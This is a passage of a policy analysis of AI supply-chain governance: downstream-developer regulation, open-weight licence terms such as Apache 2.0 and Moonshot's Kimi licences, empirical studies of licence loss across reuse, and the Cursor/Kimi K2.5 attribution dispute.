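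Like the AI guidance, the minerals guidance was voluntary, but the American and European conflict minerals rules gave companies a reason to follow it. Neither the AI Act nor the Omnibus gives companies a similar reason to follow the AI guidance. Freshfields notes that other laws, including the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, create binding duties that cover some AI-related risks, but these duties come from those laws rather than from the guidance.

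OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, considers the OECD guidance useful, but its *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* expresses disappointment that the final text doesn't identify the many risks AI poses to people and the environment. The omission probably matters most for small wrappers, which may have nobody on staff who knows which risks to look for.

### American state laws on frontier developers

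American state laws on frontier AI apply only to developers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, and the largest must also publish a safety framework. The report must include general restrictions on the model's use, much as the EU requires, but the law doesn't make a gateway or a wrapper enforce those restrictions. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also targets large developers, so neither law would cover the French company for adding instructions to someone else's model.

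California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it made misleading public statements about safety. The suit could clarify what developers owe the public, but probably not what resellers owe.

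### Whether to regulate companies that modify models

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI examine whether laws should extend further down the chain to "downstream developers", meaning anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another company's model. Their analysis does not cover companies that use a model unchanged.

They consider three options, which governments could combine. Regulators could impose duties on downstream developers, such as testing a modified model for new dangers. They could instead make the original developer responsible for reducing the risks of modification by checking customers' identities, restricting what customers can change and testing how modifications affect the model. Or they could pass no new regulation and rely on voluntary guidance and lawsuits by people who suffer harm.

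Williams and colleagues favour voluntary guidance now, and duties on original developers wherever governments regulate AI models. These developers have more money and expertise than the companies that modify their models, and many already take some of the measures. There are also far fewer of them. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. A regulator could hardly inspect all these customers, and many of them wouldn't have enough access to the model to find or fix a problem.

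Small firms would also bear a disproportionate burden. If compliance cost €100,000 a year, it would take 10% of a company's revenue if it had sales of €1 million, but only 0.01% if it had sales of €1 billion. Williams and colleagues fear that some small firms would leave the market and others would ignore the rules, expecting nobody to check. The EU has tried to reduce this burden in the AI Act by letting small companies use simpler documentation. The Omnibus extended that relief to somewhat larger firms and lowered the maximum fines they face.

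Their preferred approach also has drawbacks. A regulator with power only over the original developer couldn't act against another company that had made the model dangerous. Developers might protect themselves by banning useful modifications or keeping customers' conversations for longer, and either would give them more power over smaller companies. A developer could also set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the law forbids the developer to do.

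Williams and colleagues would add narrow duties for downstream companies if harm from modified models continues despite these measures. A company would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable if it had knowingly and significantly weakened a regulated model's safeguards, or had other reason to think its changes could be dangerous. This looks better than relying mainly on the Commission's compute threshold, because it would catch a company that deliberately removed safeguards using little compute. It might miss a company that weakened safeguards by accident, unless that company had some warning. The case for acting soon is weaker than the experiments suggest, since Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable examples of real harm from modified models.

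Putting duties on original developers first makes sense for dangers in the model itself, such as its ability to help with biological weapons. It makes less sense for duties about how people use a product, such as the employer's oversight of the hiring tool. It also works poorly for open-weight models, because a developer can't monitor or restrict modifications that people make on their own computers.

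## Licence terms of open-weight models after redistribution

Once anyone can download a model, its developer can't monitor how people use their copies or cut off their access. Its remaining means of control are the licence, which permits use on certain conditions, and the right to sue those who break them. Some licences require only that users credit the developer. Others restrict how people may use the model or make money from it.

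Most popular models come with few restrictions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models. It found that 61.4% had a permissive licence, which allows almost any use, and only 21.2% had a usage policy that was mentioned on the model's page. Restrictions may be spreading, however. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that licences with usage policies accounted for a growing share of downloads.

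### Apache 2.0 and the Kimi K3 licence

The most common licence among the 500 models was Apache 2.0, a permissive licence originally written for software. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published a more restrictive licence with its Kimi K3 model in July 2026.

| What a company does | What Apache 2.0 requires | What the Kimi K3 licence requires |
|---|---|---|
| Modifies the model for its own use | Nothing | Obey the law |
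| Republishes the model, modified or not | Include the licence, keep the notices and mark changed files | Include the copyright notice and the licence |
| Builds a product on it | Nothing more, unless the product includes a copy of the model | Display "Kimi K3" prominently if the product has over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
| Sells access to the model itself | Nothing more | Sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if the company and its affiliates take in over $20 million in any 12 months |

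The last condition counts a company's whole revenue, not just what it earns from Kimi. The newsletter Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT cites a Reuters report that Moonshot is asking some of these companies for up to 30% of their revenue from the model. A gateway that only passes requests to someone else's servers doesn't need an agreement.

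These conditions protect Moonshot's income and reputation. The only rule about conduct is that users must obey the law, which they have to do anyway. If the tax app from the earlier example ran Kimi K3 on its own computers, the licence wouldn't require an accountant to review the advice, or the app to disclose that AI had produced it.

Other licences do cover conduct. The licence for Meta's Llama 3.1 incorporates an acceptable use policy. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes that anyone who distributes a model derived from Llama must follow Meta's rules on naming, attribution and use. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, requires anyone who distributes its model to include a copy of the licence. Anyone who uses the model to train and release another must put "MiniMax" at the start of the new model's name. These are in effect flow-down clauses, and they depend on each distributor passing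 the terms on to the next recipient.

### From Hugging Face to GitHub

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, measured how often that happens. They started with 9,112 models that had more than 20 "likes" on Hugging Face and searched for their names in Python code on GitHub, where programmers publish software. Because a name might appear only in a comment, they also checked the code for about 11,000 commands that load models. They found 6,999 of the models in 136,375 projects. The paper gives the same number of projects before and after this check, so one of the two counts is probably wrong.

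The researchers then compared each model's licence with the licence files in the project that used it. Of 362,424 links between a model and a project, 35.5% involved a conflict, usually because the project had a permissive licence and the model did not. Projects were least likely to keep licences written specifically for AI models, which often restrict use. Only 0.4% of the projects that used a model with such a licence kept a licence of that kind.

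The 35.5% depends heavily on how the researchers defined a conflict. They counted one whenever a model's licence required applications to include its terms and the application's licence was incompatible with them. When they applied the European Commission's compatibility rules, which don't cover licences written for AI, the figure fell to 3.2%. They also estimated that choosing a different licence for the application could fix 86.4% of the conflicts, so many developers may have picked a familiar licence without reading the model's terms.

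Some of these conflicts may not be breaches. A project on GitHub often contains only a line of code that downloads the model from Hugging Face, where the original licence still appears. In that case, the project's permissive licence covers its own code and doesn't necessarily change the model's terms. The study also can't show whether anyone did what a licence prohibited. A project could drop a ban on surveillance from its licence and never be used for surveillance, or keep the ban and be used for surveillance anyway.

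The method also leaves out private code and most commercial products, where a breach could affect many more people. It can miss unusual licence conditions too. ScanCode LicenseDB, the catalogue used by the software that read the projects' licences, lists an earlier Kimi licence as permissive even though it requires large companies to display the model's name. A study that relied on this label would miss products that left out the name.

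### Two later counts

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. Where every licence in the chain was known, AI-specific licences carried over from model to application 4.2% of the time. StarCoder, a model for writing code, has a licence that restricts its use, but 314 of the 321 applications with a known licence had dropped it. Permissive licences stayed in place through the whole chain 95.1% of the time.

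The later study covers only models that list their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face, and it counts chains rather than single links, so the rise from 0.4% to 4.2% doesn't show that developers have become more careful. But both figures are far below the 80% or 90% per tier in the earlier arithmetic, and a single step here loses the label at least 95% of the time.

Even the modest duties in permissive licences often go unmet. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that only 5.75% of links to applications from models with a full licence and a copyright notice preserved the notice. Of 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most followed organisations on Hugging Face, only seven had both the full licence text and a copyright notice, so a company that wanted to comply often lacked text it needed to copy.

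### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

The best-known recent dispute over an open-weight licence began in March 2026, when Cursor, an American company that makes a popular AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built it on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Users noticed a reference to Kimi in a web address connected with the model. One of them quoted the licence in a thread on Cursor's forum, *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, and asked why Cursor hadn't followed it.

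Kimi K2.5's licence was a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. It had the same thresholds as the K3 licence in the table for displaying the model's name, but no condition for companies that sell access. Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a company blog post, describes it as almost certain that Cursor had passed the revenue threshold by late 2025. If so, and if no other agreement applied, Cursor should have displayed the name prominently in its product.

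Cursor confirmed the connection within days. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the base model. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger said of the omission, "It was a miss." The licence expressly covered "derivative works", so it had no exception for heavily modified models, but its wording was vague. Duan, a licensing researcher, had already asked in *A new kind of badgeware license?* (2025) what counted as a derivative work, and whether a company that only used Kimi to clean its training data would have to display the name.

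Moonshot didn't publicly insist on the naming duty. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had access to the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an "authorized commercial partnership". The terms of this partnership aren't public, so they may already have released Cursor from the duty, or Moonshot may have chosen not to enforce it. Cursor later named Kimi K2.5 as the base model in *A technical report on Composer 2*, a post by Rush. This credited Moonshot, but most people who use a coding tool don't read its technical reports.

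Moonshot's next licence, for K3, was stricter. Willison (2026) points out that it is no longer labelled a modified MIT licence and that it adds the condition for companies that sell access. It also exempts anyone who uses the model through a "certified inference partner" from both commercial conditions. A company in Cursor's position could therefore avoid the naming duty by buying from a host that Moonshot has approved. This gives Moonshot back some control, because a host can close customer accounts.

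If Robinson is right that a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the base model, Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot had. That is far above the European Commission's one-third threshold, so Cursor would probably be responsible for Composer 2 as a model developer under the EU's AI Act. Moonshot's own safety tests would also be a poor guide to how Composer 2 behaves after so much extra training.

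Political pressure may lead Cursor to stop using Chinese open-weight models. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cursor, which SpaceX bought in August, told two US House committees it would explore phasing out these models because of geopolitical risk.

### Why restrictions are hard to enforce

The Cursor dispute was about attribution, not safety. Neither Chae and colleagues nor the three studies by Jewitt and colleagues report a case in which a developer enforced an open-weight licence on safety grounds. A developer could have settled such a case privately, but there are several reasons to expect safety enforcement to be rare.

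A developer may not own a copyright in its model. Software licences rely on copyright, which generally requires a human author, but an automated training process produces a model's parameters. Chae and colleagues think courts are less likely to protect parameters than ordinary code, though no court has settled the question.

Suppose a developer bans surveillance in its licence. A second company modifies the model and republishes it under Apache 2.0, and a third builds a surveillance product on that version without ever seeing the ban. If the developer holds copyright in the model, it can probably sue the third company for using it without permission. If it has only a contract, it may have a claim only against the second company, because the third never agreed to the developer's licence.

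The second company might not have agreed to the terms either. American courts are often reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to, unless the user knew or should have known about them. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the 500 models in Chae and colleagues' sample. Alibaba has a usage policy for them, but neither the model pages nor the licences refer to it. Most Qwen models are licensed under Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights without restricting use. Chae and colleagues argue that such a licence often overrides a separate usage policy.

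Even a developer with a strong legal case must first discover the breach. Users found Kimi inside a product that anyone could try. Someone who runs a model on a private computer to write malware leaves no such trace for the developer. Fingerprinting might identify the model, but only if investigators could find it and query it.

European law could also discourage developers from adding restrictions. The AI Act exempts only free and open-source models from documentation duties, and the usual definition of open source doesn't allow a licence to exclude particular fields of use. A developer who bans dangerous uses of a smaller model could therefore have more documentation duties than one who bans nothing.

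### Large firms and hosting companies

Licences still have some force against large companies, which have money to lose and are easy to find. Courts have enforced the conditions of open-source software licences. Jewitt and colleagues cite a 2024 ruling in which a French appeal court awarded substantial damages against the telecoms company Orange. Cursor responded within days to complaints about a missing name, without a lawsuit. A company that wants to be bought, or to sell to banks, also has reason to avoid legal doubt about its main product.

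Hosting companies can turn a licence into an ordinary contract. Databricks, which offers Kimi models to business customers, forbids those customers from removing Moonshot's notices or using the models to develop competing products. The K3 licence contains no ban on competing products, so a host's customer can face stricter terms than someone who downloads the weights. But a host can pass on only the restrictions it receives or writes itself. The section on out-of-scope uses on Microsoft Azure's *FW Kimi K2.5* page states that the provider hasn't supplied this information.

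Large organisations have a poor record of including copyright notices, which suggests that having lawyers isn't enough to ensure they comply with a licence. They may pay more attention to a ban on surveillance than to a notice requirement, but nobody has measured this. The people a developer would most want to stop, such as criminals, have the least reason to care about a licence. Licence restrictions are therefore more useful against harms that could come from a well-known company's product, such as a hiring tool that treats applicants unfairly, than against cyberattacks.

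Chae and colleagues accept that most enforcement can't come from lawsuits. They suggest making people acknowledge safety information before they download a model, having sites such as Hugging Face remove models repeatedly linked to misuse, and rewriting Apache 2.0 to include a usage policy. *On Durable Data Usage Policies across AI Model Supply Chain* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules that software can read and apply to each new version of a model. These measures would help people who mean to comply, but wouldn't stop someone from removing the rules and sharing a copy elsewhere.

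A developer can instead try to limit what the model can do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before it released that model's weights in October. Unlike a licence term, this limit remains when someone copies the file. It also affects security researchers who have good reasons to want the missing skill. A determined group could try to train the skill back in, but that would take data, expertise and computing power, whereas deleting a licence takes none of these.
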